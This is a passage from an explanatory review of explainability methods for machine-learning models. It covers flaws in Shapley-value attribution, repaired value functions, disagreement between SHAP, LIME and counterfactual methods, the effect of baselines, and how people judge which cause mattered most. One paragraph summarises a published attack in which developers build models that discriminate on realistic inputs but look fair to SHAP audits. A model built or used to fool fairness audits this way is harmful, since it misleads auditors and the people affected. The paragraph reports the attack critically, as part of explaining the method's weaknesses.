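*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that in some models an irrelevant input has a higher Shapley value than a relevant one. As before, an input is "relevant" if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and "irrelevant" otherwise. For the benefits assistant, though, the Shapley values look sensible, and the passage about parking would score zero.

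They originally set out to check how closely the SHAP software approximates exact Shapley values. The software's rankings of inputs almost never matched the exact rankings, but the exact values also gave credit to irrelevant inputs, which better software could not fix.

### An irrelevant input with the only nonzero score

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives an abstract example with two inputs. It could describe a model that predicts what a phone customer will pay for a day. The first input, x₁, is 1 if the customer has a flat-rate plan and 0 if they pay as they go. The second, x₂, is 1 at the weekend and 0 on a weekday.

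| | Weekday (x₂ = 0) | Weekend (x₂ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay as you go (x₁ = 0) | £4 | £0 |
| Flat rate (x₁ = 1) | £1 | £1 |

Suppose we want to explain the £1 charge for a flat-rate customer at the weekend. The plan is sufficient, because flat-rate customers pay £1 on any day. It is also necessary, because without it the customer would have paid nothing. The day is neither sufficient nor necessary, and a program that checks the plan first could return £1 without checking the day.

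To calculate the Shapley values, we remove an input by averaging over its possible values, with all four combinations equally likely:

- v(no inputs) = (4 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5
- v(plan) = 1
- v(day) = (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5
- v(both) = 1

| Order | Plan adds | Day adds |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, then day | −0.5 | 0 |
| Day, then plan | +0.5 | −1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | −0.5 |

The day scores −0.5, and the plan scores 0 because its two contributions cancel out. Learning that the customer has a flat rate lowers the charge we expect if we know nothing else about them, but raises it if we already know it is the weekend. The scores describe real changes in the expected charge, but they wrongly rank the day above the plan if we read them as a measure of what determined this charge.

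The error can be as large as we like. Marques-Silva and colleagues set the two pay-as-you-go charges to 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, which always gives the plan a score of 0 and the day a score of α. Our prices correspond to α = −0.5. If α were 100, the day would score 100, even though flat-rate customers would still pay £1 on any day.

A fixed baseline doesn't solve the problem either. If we compare the customer with someone who pays as they go on a weekday, the charge falls from £4 to £1. The Shapley values divide this fall into −1 for the plan and −2 for the day.

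### Changing the value function

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the average includes some sets of inputs that should not count, and concludes that any tool based on these Shapley values is fundamentally flawed. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) instead blame the value function. In the phone example, v averages the charges themselves, so the £4 and £0 that other customers pay affect the scores for a customer who pays neither.

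Their repair sets v(S) to 1 if keeping the inputs in S guarantees the original output, and to 0 otherwise. The flat-rate plan guarantees a £1 charge and the weekend does not, so v(plan) and v(both) are 1, while v(no inputs) and v(day) are 0. The plan now adds 1 in both orders and the day adds nothing, so they score 1 and 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that with this value function, an input scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

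They also consider a milder change, in which v(S) is the probability that the output stays the same when we keep S, which is the probability of sufficiency that Watson and colleagues used. The plan's Shapley value is then 0.5 and the day's is 0. Létoffé and colleagues tried this change on six small decision trees known to cause trouble. The ordinary SHAP software scored an irrelevant input above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the modified version never did.

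But the milder change doesn't fully solve the problem. Huang and Marques-Silva describe a yes/no model that outputs x₂ if x₁ is 1, and x₃ otherwise. For the input (1, 0, 1) it outputs 0. Since x₁ is 1, x₃ has no effect, and the only minimal sufficient set is {x₁, x₂}. With all combinations equally likely, the scores are as follows.

| Value function | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the output stays the same | 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
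| 1 if the output is guaranteed, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The irrelevant input x₃ gets a score in the first row because it would matter if x₁ were 0, and the average includes those cases. Its score is still the smallest of the three. But *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes/no models with any number of inputs, so large numerical outputs are not the only cause of misleading rankings.

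The repaired scores give an input credit for helping to guarantee the output. We could instead give credit for being able to change the output, so that v(S) is 1 if changing the inputs in S can alter it. Létoffé and colleagues prove that every input gets the same score either way. An input that gets the credit in one order under the first test gets it in the reverse order under the second. For example, if we keep passages in the order A, C, B, then C completes a sufficient set. If we instead change them in the order B, C, A, then changing B alone has no effect but changing B and C does, so C gets the credit again. Since the scores are averages over all orders, they are equal under the two tests.

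The repair doesn't change the scores for the benefits assistant, because the assistant's output is already 1 exactly when the passages we keep guarantee "eligible".

### What the repaired scores give up

The repaired scores ignore the size of the change. The plan would score 1 and the day 0 even if the weekday charge were £4,000. The scores still work if we want to know what determined the charge, but they don't help a customer who wants to know how much the plan costs or saves them.

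The repaired Shapley values can also be harder to calculate. For some types of logical circuit, the ordinary values can be computed quickly, but Létoffé and colleagues show that computing the repaired ones is NP-hard. Marques-Silva and colleagues avoid this difficulty with a program called nuSHAP, which tests sufficiency only against a sample of cases. A set of inputs passes if all sampled cases with the same values for those inputs get the same output. A set may pass only because the sample has few such cases, so it may not be sufficient for the model itself.

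On 11 datasets, they compared nuSHAP's rankings with those of the ordinary software, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few inputs. The average overlap was 0.84 for a dataset of flower measurements, 0.37 for census data on income and about 0 for images of handwritten digits. They take this as evidence that the ordinary scores mislead. The results do show that the choice of value function matters in practice, but a low overlap doesn't show which ranking is better. For the digit images, nuSHAP had fewer than 3,000 samples for testing sets of pixels drawn from 784, so its own ranking may be unreliable.

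The all-or-nothing value function also treats all insufficient sets alike. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, point out that one insufficient set may rule out many more ways of changing the output than another. Their scores, called AxFi, take this into account. They list the minimal contrastive sets (those whose change can alter the output) and weight each by the number of altered cases it covers. A set S gets credit for every contrastive set that it shares an input with, because keeping that input blocks that way of changing the output. If there are n contrastive sets Y with weights w, the Shapley version of the score for input i is

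(1/n) × Σ w/|Y|, summed over the sets Y that contain i.

The Banzhaf version replaces |Y| with 2 to the power |Y| − 1, so it gives less credit to the members of large sets.

The benefits assistant has two minimal contrastive sets, {C} and {A, B}, and each covers one altered case. Both versions therefore give C a score of 1/2 and A and B 1/4 each. The ranking is the same as with the ordinary Shapley values, but the record (C) now scores twice as high as each copy of the rule (A or B) instead of four times as high. A gets some credit because keeping it blocks one of the two ways of losing the answer.

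Huang and colleagues assume that the inputs are independent, and they acknowledge that the number of contrastive sets can grow exponentially. On one dataset of vehicles, AxFi took over eight minutes on average, while SHAP took a thousandth of a second. AxFi was faster on decision trees, but the comparison used a slow, general version of SHAP because the fast version did not support those trees. AxFi also often picked different top inputs from an earlier score that counts how often each input appears in minimal sufficient sets. Both scores give irrelevant inputs zero, so requiring this alone doesn't determine how to rank the relevant ones.

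### From a score to a statement about the model

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that there is no standard procedure for turning a Shapley value into a statement about how a model behaves. This objection also applies to the repaired scores.

Inputs that play different roles in a decision can have the same Shapley value. Suppose one lender approves applicants who have both a job and a guarantor, and another approves applicants who have either. Both lenders approve an applicant who has both. With a baseline of no job and no guarantor, the job and the guarantor each have a Shapley value of 1/2 at both lenders. Yet the job is necessary but not sufficient for approval at the first lender, and sufficient but not necessary at the second. The repaired value function gives the same scores here.

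The sign of a score can mislead too. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with one input,

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²,

where x averages 0 across the population and has a variance of 1. The average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so x has a Shapley value of +2. Since 1 is above average and the score is positive, this person might try to raise x further. But 2 is the highest possible output, so any change would lower it.

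Shapley values can also hide large differences between inputs. If a model multiplies independent inputs that each average 0, its average output is 0 unless every input is fixed at its actual value, so all the inputs get equal Shapley values. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets 1/2.

Shapley values also depend on what we count as one input, even when the assistant and the prompt stay the same. If we treat the two copies of the rule as a single input, the rule and the record score 1/2 each. Counting the copies separately lowers their combined score to 1/3 and raises the record's to 2/3. Kumar and colleagues make this point about a protected attribute and another field that always matches it. Two fairness audits of the same model could report different scores for the protected attribute, depending on whether they count the matching field separately.

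A developer could even exploit how SHAP removes inputs. When it replaces inputs without regard to the others, it creates unrealistic combinations of values. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack that uses these combinations. The attackers built models that discriminate when given realistic applicants but behave differently on the unrealistic combinations, so the SHAP scores make the models look fair.

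These problems matter mainly when people read the scores incautiously. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP measures but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for release. Kumar and colleagues accept, though, that Shapley values match common intuitions when a model simply adds up its inputs.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this kind of complaint into a theorem. It covers any attribution method that is

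- complete, meaning that its scores add up to the output minus the average baseline output;
- linear, meaning that if a model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

The theorem applies to both SHAP and integrated gradients. It concerns people who use a score to choose between two claims about how the output changes near an input's actual value, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income".

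Suppose a credit model uses only income. It estimates the chance of repayment at 40% for the baseline income of £20,000 and at 70% for an applicant who earns £50,000. Completeness requires a score of 30 percentage points for income. The score is the same whether the model's estimate is still rising at £50,000 or peaked at £45,000 and is already falling, so it doesn't show whether earning slightly more would help the applicant. Conversely, two models can give identical estimates for incomes between £45,000 and £55,000 but different scores for income, because their estimates differ at £20,000.

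Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no rule for choosing between the claims on the basis of the score can beat random guessing. They make two assumptions:

1. The input can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the range we are asking about.
2. The model comes from a class flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near the actual value with different, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

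Linear models don't satisfy the second assumption, and most methods give the right answer for them. The theorem also doesn't directly cover passages that are either present or absent, though the two lenders show a similar ambiguity there.

The theorem is about the worst case. Any given rule will fail on some models, but the models that people actually train might not be among them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They tested whether the scores could predict which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

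SHAP explains how an output differs from a baseline and does not claim to predict the effect of small changes, so one could call these tests unfair to it. That is a good defence of the method, but people do use it to make such predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured outcome. The phone customer's plan also had a Shapley value of zero, even though removing it would have changed the charge.

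They recommend deciding what we want to know and then running the model on enough altered inputs to find out. This can take many runs. In their example, checking whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000, even assuming that the model's output cannot change too abruptly.

### Do interacting causes have shares?

The objections so far presuppose that each of a model's inputs has a true importance, which the Shapley value may fail to measure. An older objection is that when causes interact, they may have no true shares to measure. Lewontin (1974), in *Annotation*, made this argument about genes and environment. If two people build a wall by laying bricks, we can count how many each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each built.

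The philosopher Elliott Sober developed the argument in the 1980s. We can say how much gravity and an electrical force each contribute to a particle's acceleration because the two forces add up. Genes and environment have no common measure, so we can't say how many centimetres of one person's height came from each.

For the importing firm, this objection applies to 39 of the increase of 86 in spending, because that part came from interactions, which no factor produced alone. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the factors involved, but no measurement of the firm could confirm that an equal division is correct.

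Defenders of the Shapley value can accept this and say that the value is a convention for dividing credit. Suppose a patient would not have developed cancer without both smoking and exposure to asbestos. The but-for test then attributes the whole illness to each. A court that has to divide the damages between a tobacco company and an employer still needs shares that add up to 100%. If it has no other reason to favour either side, an equal split is reasonable, even if the court doesn't believe that smoking caused half of the tumour. Some philosophers do want shares of causation to carry moral weight, and *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010) bases partial responsibility for an outcome on partial causal contribution.

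The Shapley value is a useful convention because it gives redundant inputs some credit and its scores add up to the change we want to explain. Marques-Silva and colleagues, among its harshest critics, want to keep it and change only the value function. Kumar and colleagues discuss another convention, which averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so that an input gets no credit for information it inherits from another. To choose between these versions, we have to decide what the credit is for. An engineer who only wants to know whether the assistant needed passage A can delete the passage and run the prompt again.

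## How much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from their definitions?

In the benefits example, any disagreement had to come from the definitions. Two programs that a bank might use can also differ in their baselines and in how accurately they estimate their scores. If they assign different importance to an applicant's income, the definitions, the baselines or estimation error could be responsible.

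### The disagreement problem

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Krishna, Han and colleagues, gave the issue its name. The researchers interviewed data scientists, and 84% said they ran into the problem in their everyday work. They also compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight predictive models, according to the study's code repository.

The measures of disagreement mostly compare rankings. Rank agreement is the share of the top few inputs that two methods put in the same position. If one method ranks the top three as income, savings and age, and another ranks them as savings, income and age, both pick the same inputs, but their rank agreement is one third because only age is in the same position. Rank correlation compares the whole order.

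Leading methods often disagreed by these measures, and Krishna and colleagues found that practitioners often resolved the disagreements with ad hoc rules of thumb. The study left the causes of disagreement to later work. Differences in definitions, baselines or sampling can all lower rank agreement, and the cause can't be identified from the score alone.

The amount of disagreement also depends on the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats it as something developers can control during training. This makes sense because two methods with different definitions may agree about a model without interactions between inputs but disagree about one with them.

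### Are the top-ranked inputs necessary or sufficient?

Mothilal and colleagues tested two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, against explicit definitions of necessity and sufficiency. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. It uses the formula's coefficients as the importance scores.

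In the necessity test, a program searched for counterfactuals (altered versions of a case that reverse the prediction) but could change only one input, such as the one SHAP had ranked first. The necessity score is the share of the requested counterfactuals that the program found. In the sufficiency test, the program had to keep that input fixed but could change all the others. The sufficiency score is how far its success rate fell compared with when it could change every input. For example, income is sufficient for a loan decision if changing the other inputs can never reverse that decision.

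Two programs generated the counterfactuals. One follows a method by Wachter and colleagues and looks for a small change that reverses the prediction. The other, DiCE, also tries to make its counterfactuals differ from one another. The tests covered 200 cases from each of three datasets. Adult-Income and LendingClub have eight inputs each, and German-Credit has 20.

On German-Credit, no top-three input had a necessity score above 50%, and many scored below 30%. The results for Adult-Income were similar but less extreme. Sufficiency scores were near zero on both datasets. LendingClub differed because it includes a loan grade that the lender had already calculated from the applicant's credit score and other facts. LIME ranked the grade first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top input almost always reversed the prediction when the researchers asked for one counterfactual, but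 the input's sufficiency score was still below 20%.

Inputs with higher LIME or SHAP scores generally had higher necessity scores too. The one exception was LIME's second-ranked input on Adult-Income, which was usually education.

Some of the low scores come from the design of the test. The researchers requested up to eight different counterfactuals per case, but the loan grade has only seven levels, so changing it alone can produce at most six. Its necessity score for eight counterfactuals therefore cannot exceed 75%, even if every change of grade reverses the prediction. On German-Credit, they also compared each of the top three inputs with the other 17 inputs changed together. Changing 17 inputs would be expected to reverse more predictions than changing one, and it reversed nearly all of them.

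The sufficiency test is also very demanding. If we froze the applicant's record in the benefits example, deleting both copies of the rule could still change the answer. The record would therefore score zero for sufficiency, although it has the highest Shapley value and is the only necessary passage. Near-zero sufficiency is normal for a single input when the output depends on several. The results show that a high LIME or SHAP score isn't evidence that an input is sufficient, but they don't show that the score is wrong.

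Mothilal and colleagues also turned the counterfactuals into importance scores by counting how often each input changed. On German-Credit, the correlation of the resulting DiCE scores with LIME and SHAP was below 0.25 and sometimes negative. DiCE's top two inputs in 98% of cases were ones that LIME ranked 13th and 18th.

The difference between necessity and other definitions doesn't explain all of this disagreement, because two methods can share a definition and still disagree a lot. The two counterfactual programs, DiCE and Wachter's method, use the same scoring rule, but they agreed with each other less than Wachter's method agreed with LIME and SHAP. They differ mainly because DiCE selects for varied counterfactuals, which changes the alternatives it uses.

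### From eight inputs to 222

The disagreement was greater in a hospital model that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted. Of its 222 inputs, 13 describe the patient's condition on arrival, 9 are demographic, and 200 each record whether the patient has a particular complaint. LIME and SHAP had agreed closely on average scores for the two datasets with eight inputs, but the correlation between them was almost zero on the hospital model.

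An auditor who used only LIME might conclude that the model was fair, because LIME gave more weight to the complaints than to demographic inputs such as race and gender. SHAP and DiCE ranked the demographic inputs higher. LIME's ranking was also a poor guide to necessity here, since changing only its third-ranked input produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing only its first or second. In about 26% of cases, that third input was the triage nurse's severity rating.

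LIME and SHAP agreed far less with 222 inputs than with eight, although their definitions were the same in both cases. A model with more inputs has room for more interactions, which can make the two definitions produce more different scores. But more inputs also make both methods' scores harder to estimate from a limited sample. The treatment of ties also matters, because SHAP gave many complaints scores close to zero and the researchers gave tied inputs the lowest rank in their tie.

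One way to separate disagreement caused by definitions from disagreement caused by sampling error is to run each method twice with different random samples. If two runs of SHAP disagree almost as much as SHAP and LIME do, sampling error alone could explain the difference between the two methods.

The same uncertainty affects a later study of oil and gas prospects. Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, explain the conflict between LIME and SHAP by their different definitions of importance. For one model and 101 test prospects, LIME ranked an index of seismic evidence first 48 times and a calibrated probability of success first 25 times. SHAP ranked the index first 20 times and the probability first 55 times. These counts are consistent with that explanation, but also with a large sampling error.

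Chowdhury and colleagues also test sufficiency differently, by copying an input's value into cases with the opposite prediction and counting how many predictions change. This measure is close to Pearl's probability of sufficiency. The applicant's record could do well on this test, because adding it to a prompt that already has the rule produces "eligible", but it would score zero on the test that Mothilal and colleagues used. The tests for judging attribution methods can therefore also disagree because of their definitions.

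### One haemorrhage or all of them

Bharti and colleagues compared regions of images instead of single inputs. They applied several existing methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, to 20 brain scans in which a model had detected a haemorrhage. They then kept the pixels that scored above a threshold and tested whether the resulting region was sufficient or necessary.

Many of the methods found sufficient regions at low thresholds, but none found necessary ones. The researchers' program, which searches directly for regions that are sufficient, necessary or both, did find necessary ones. In the scans they examined, the sufficient region covered one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, while the necessary region included at least part of every haemorrhage.

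A real model's output can be overdetermined. When an image shows several haemorrhages, one can be enough for a positive result, so hiding it changes little while the others are visible. A doctor who took that sufficient region as a map of the bleeding would miss some of it.

The researchers found something similar when they tested a smile-detecting model on 100 photographs. The sufficient region was just the smile, while the necessary region also included the dimples and eyes. When the researchers removed only the smile and had another model fill the gap, it drew a new smile, because the rest of the face still suggested one. When they removed the larger region, half of the new faces had no smile. If they had covered the mouth with a grey patch instead, the mouth alone might have counted as necessary, so this result depends on the baseline as well as the definition.

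Bharti and colleagues' comparison of their own sufficient and necessary regions comes close to isolating the effect of the definition. For the brain scans, they kept the model, images and search method the same and changed only the weight on sufficiency or necessity. Some error remains because the search was approximate. Their comparison with existing methods isolates the definition less well, because those methods were not designed to find such regions, and the researchers' program optimised the same quantities that they used to judge the results. Region size also matters, since on the photographs the "necessary" regions were larger than the "sufficient" ones and were also more sufficient.

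### Same definition, different baseline

Koenen and Wright (2024) argue in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that baselines are the main cause of disagreement. A baseline can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model adds two inputs, x₁ and x₂, whose averages are 0 and 2, and an applicant has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, x₁ contributes 1 and x₂ contributes 2, so x₂ ranks first. If the baseline is each input's average instead, x₁ still contributes 1 but x₂ contributes 0, so x₁ ranks first.

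| Baseline | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 0 |

Since the model has no interactions, each input's effect on its own, its Shapley value and its leave-one-out effect all give these same scores. Changing only the baseline has taken x₂ from most important to irrelevant.

Whether the two baselines disagree depends on how we measure disagreement. The score for x₂ is always 2 points lower with the average baseline, so the two sets of scores for x₂ are perfectly correlated across applicants, even though the rankings of inputs for individual applicants often differ. Koenen and Wright saw this pattern in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending. Rank measures like those of Krishna and colleagues showed disagreement, but the scores from most methods other than plain gradients were highly correlated across cases.

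They then trained networks on artificial data with 12 inputs, repeated this 200 times, and compared each method's scores with the true contributions. When they centred the inputs on zero, most methods agreed well. Plain gradients were the main exception, and for numerical inputs they were often no better than guessing. But in another test, where half of 20 inputs had no effect, plain gradients separated relevant from irrelevant inputs almost perfectly if the effects were linear. Gradients can therefore be a good way to find out which inputs a model uses, even though they are poor estimates of how much an input contributed to one output.

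Koenen and Wright's conclusion that disagreement is "mainly caused by different baselines" is stronger than these simulations support. Their artificial outcomes were sums of separate effects, with no interactions and no correlated inputs. In such data, most of the definitions must agree once the baseline is fixed, so the simulations could reveal little disagreement caused by the definitions. The simulations do show that baselines alone can cause a lot of disagreement. The COMPAS result suggests that this also happens with real data, but it covers only one dataset.

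### Simulations with a known answer

Raskutti and colleagues start from the opposite position, that methods often disagree because they answer different questions. They define each kind of importance by what it would take for an input to be irrelevant. Besides the functional kind, where changing the input does not change the model's output, they distinguish four others:

- Marginal: the input, taken alone, carries no information about the outcome.
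- Conditional: the input adds no information once we know all the others.
- Risk-based: the best available model predicts equally well without the input.
- Causal: changing the input in the real world would not change the outcome.

Suppose a model averages the readings of two thermometers that always agree. Each reading is functionally relevant, because changing it alone would change the model's output, but conditionally irrelevant, because it adds no information once the other reading is known. A method that measures functional relevance can therefore score a reading highly while a method that measures conditional relevance gives it zero, and both can be correct under their own definitions.

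Functional importance concerns a particular model, while other kinds of importance concern the data or the world the data came from. Two methods may therefore rank inputs differently because they are explaining different things.

To test how much the definitions matter, Raskutti and colleagues created ten kinds of artificial data with 18 inputs, 12 of them pure noise. When a method needed a prediction function, they generally gave it the true formula instead of a trained model, so that errors in learning the formula would not affect the scores. Some methods still had to estimate their scores from limited data.

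In one dataset, the formula used both members of several nearly identical pairs of inputs. Integrated gradients gave both members high scores, which is correct for functional importance. LOCO, which measures how much worse a model predicts without an input, gave them all low scores. This follows largely from its definition, since either member can substitute for the other. But the pairs' scores were so low that the estimation errors for the noise inputs were about as large, so LOCO's scores no longer separated the pairs from the noise.

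In another dataset, inputs formed chains in which each influenced the next and only the last affected the outcome directly. Sage, a Shapley method based on prediction error, gave credit to the earlier inputs because they help when the last one is missing, even though they add nothing once it is known. Sage therefore disagreed with methods that test for conditional importance, as we would expect from their definitions.

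The results for MinSHAP show why a score alone may not reveal the source of a disagreement. MinSHAP replaces the Shapley value's average over sets with the smallest contribution that an input makes to any set. It gave zero to every input in two datasets where inputs mattered only in combination. Those zeros follow from the definition, because an input adds nothing until the inputs it combines with are present. MinSHAP also gave zero to every input in a dataset where each relevant input had a close substitute. For the relevant inputs, those zeros were a mistake, because their true contributions were small but not zero and sampling error pushed the minimum down to zero.

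Raskutti and colleagues also applied 12 methods to 461 breast tumour samples with 300 molecular measurements. MinSHAP again scored every measurement zero. Among the other 11 methods, 80.1% of the variation in scores lay along a single dimension, which separated methods that spread importance over many measurements from those that concentrated it on a few. A second dimension accounted for another 13.8% and seemed to separate methods that test for information the other inputs lack from methods that track changes in the model's output. The protein beta-catenin, for instance, scored highly on integrated gradients, but a test of conditional importance did not detect it.

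Neither percentage is the share of disagreement that comes from definitions. Some methods explained a random forest, while others used a separately trained model or no shared model. Noise can also spread a method's scores widely. The researchers averaged four runs, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

From this, they conclude that researchers should not benchmark methods against each other unless the methods are known to have the same target. That seems right for benchmarks meant only to find the best method. But Koenen and Wright's test of plain gradients suggests a slightly weaker rule, that a benchmark should state its question and score every method against it. A method may do well on a question it was not designed to answer, and we can find this out only by including the method in the comparison.

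### Passages that overlap

Retrieved documents should be useful for comparing the definitions, because some repeat each other and others have to be combined. *MaxShapley* (2025) accounts for both cases when dividing credit among the sources of an AI-generated search answer. It splits the answer into key points and uses a language model to score how well each source supports each point. For each point, only the highest score in a set of sources counts towards the set's value.

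Suppose an answer has one key point, which source A supports with a score of 1 and source B with a score of 0.6. The value is 1 with both sources, 1 with A alone and 0.6 with B alone. The leave-one-out effects are 0.4 for A and 0 for B, whereas the Shapley values are 0.7 and 0.3. Both methods use the same value function and are calculated exactly, so the whole difference comes from their definitions.

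However, MaxShapley measures support, not what caused the model to write the answer. If the rule and the record were equally important key points in the benefits assistant example, MaxShapley would give half the credit to the record and a quarter to each copy of the rule, compared with the earlier Shapley values of 2/3 and 1/6. Both calculations use the Shapley value, but MaxShapley gives the rule credit even when the record is missing and the assistant could not have answered "eligible".

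Methods that rerun the model on different sets of documents also have problems when documents overlap. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses Shapley-style scores for retrieved documents, but one step assumes that the documents are independent. The paper describes this assumption as unrealistic, because documents retrieved for the same question are likely to overlap.

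Overlap can also make a method disagree with the answer key. Yuan and colleagues point out that many benchmarks accept only one location for a fact and count every other copy as wrong. If one method cites A and another cites B, the benchmark will mark one of them wrong even though both passages state the same rule.

### Is there a share to measure?

None of these experiments measures what share of the disagreement comes from definitions. We could try to measure it by calculating all scores exactly for one model and changing the definition and the baseline separately, but the measured share may depend on which we change first.

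The four-input experiment by Fumagalli and colleagues is simple enough to show this. Their model was

f = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

where every input was 1 in the case they explained and averaged 0 in the data. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the baseline made no difference, so any gap between the scores came from the definitions. For correlations of 0.9, we can work out the scores for x₁ from the formula.

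| How we replace missing inputs | Effect alone of x₁ | Leave-one-out effect of x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Values that fit the inputs we keep | 6.5 | 0.14 |

Suppose one analyst reports the effect alone with a fixed baseline, which is 2, and another reports the leave-one-out effect with fitted values, which is 0.14. How much of this gap is due to their definitions depends on the order of the changes, because switching definitions can raise or lower the score depending on the baseline. If we change the definition first, the score rises by 2, and the change of baseline then lowers it by 3.86. If we change the baseline first, the score rises by 4.5, and the change of definition then lowers it by 6.36.

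Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value does, assigns −2.18 to the definition and +0.32 to the baseline, but this is only a convention for dividing credit between interacting causes, as it was for the importing firm.

In some cases, definitions disagree only because of how we replace the missing inputs. Bharti and colleagues tested a linear model with ten correlated inputs, using replacement values consistent with the inputs they kept. The best set of inputs changed as they shifted the weight from necessity to sufficiency. With a fixed baseline, it would not have changed, because each set's distance from sufficiency in a linear model then equals its distance from necessity. For example, if f = 3x₁ + 2x₂, both inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0, keeping only x₁ leaves the output 2 below its original value (the distance from sufficiency), and removing only x₁ leaves it 2 above the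 baseline (the distance from necessity).

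## What do people mean when they say that one factor mattered most?

When lightning sets a forest on fire, most people say the lightning caused the fire and don't mention the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Language models learned phrases such as "mattered most" from human writing, so it is worth finding out which of the definitions, if any, people follow when they use such phrases.

### General weight and effect on one choice

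Suppose someone looking for a flat says that rent matters more to them than size. They score each flat by

value = size in m² − (monthly rent in £)/10.

Across the city, sizes run from 30 to 100 m² and rents from £600 to £2,000. Size can change the score by 70 points and rent by 140, so rent matters more in general. But suppose the last two flats on their list are 50 m² for £1,000 and 60 m² for £1,020. The second is 10 points better on size and only 2 points worse on rent, so they take it. Size decided this choice, even though rent usually matters more to them.

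The psychologist William Goldstein called these the global and local interpretations of importance. We can't tell from the weights in the formula which factor is more important in either sense, because the weights depend on the units, as gradients do. According to a grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research funding, importance has no meaningful interpretation in standard utility theories, yet decision makers find it a natural idea.

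Pajala, Korhonen and Wallenius (2019) find it surprisingly common for researchers to assume that a more important factor has a larger weight. To test this assumption, they asked people which of two criteria for an apartment was more important, and also had them choose between apartments described by four such criteria.

Another test is to change the range of options. If people mean the local kind of importance, halving the spread of rents should halve the importance of rent. Goldstein found that people's judgements responded to the range relatively well, but Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron found little response in five of their six experiments. A trade-off, however, should not depend on the range. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, gives the example of paying $100 to reduce the annual risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and treats the range of other options as irrelevant to what that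 reduction is worth. So when someone says that rent is important to them, we can't assume they have a particular set of flats in mind.

### Two causes that were both needed, or each enough

Psychologists use the term "causal selection" for picking out one cause of an event from several. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, studied it with short stories. In one, Suzy and Billy enter a room at the same time and a motion detector goes off. Some participants read that the detector needs two people to set it off, and others read that one is enough. Suzy is always supposed to be there, but Billy is allowed in the room only in some versions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off.

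The first experiment used four stories about breaking rules, and the second used four about unlikely events, such as a high roll of the dice. After exclusions, 426 people took part in the first and 370 in the second.

| | Cause was unusual | Cause was normal |
|---|---|---|
| Rules: both causes needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Rules: either cause enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Probability: both causes needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
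| Probability: either cause enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

Making a cause unusual raised its rating when both causes were needed and lowered it when either was enough. The but-for test can't explain this, because whether Billy was needed to set off the detector doesn't depend on whether he had permission. People also didn't always give higher ratings to causes that were needed. When Billy followed the rules, his average rating was 3.37 if he was needed and 4.18 if he wasn't.

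Blaming the person who broke the rules does not fully explain the ratings, because blame should also have raised Billy's rating when either person was enough, and that rating fell. Blame may still play some part. Breaking a rule raised the rating less when the outcome was good, and Icard and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with a good result. *Following the FAD* goes further and defends the view that everyday claims about causes are largely claims about responsibility.

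Icard and colleagues explain their results by combining necessity and sufficiency. On their account, we imagine the situation again, sometimes with the cause and sometimes without it. When we imagine it without the cause, we ask whether the outcome would still have happened. When we imagine it with the cause, we ask whether the cause would have been enough even if other things had been different. The strength of a cause C is then

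P(not C) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency,

where P(C) is how likely we are to imagine C happening. We imagine unusual events less often, so the strength of an unusual cause depends mostly on whether it was necessary, while that of a normal cause depends mostly on whether it was sufficient.

### A hundred versions of one game

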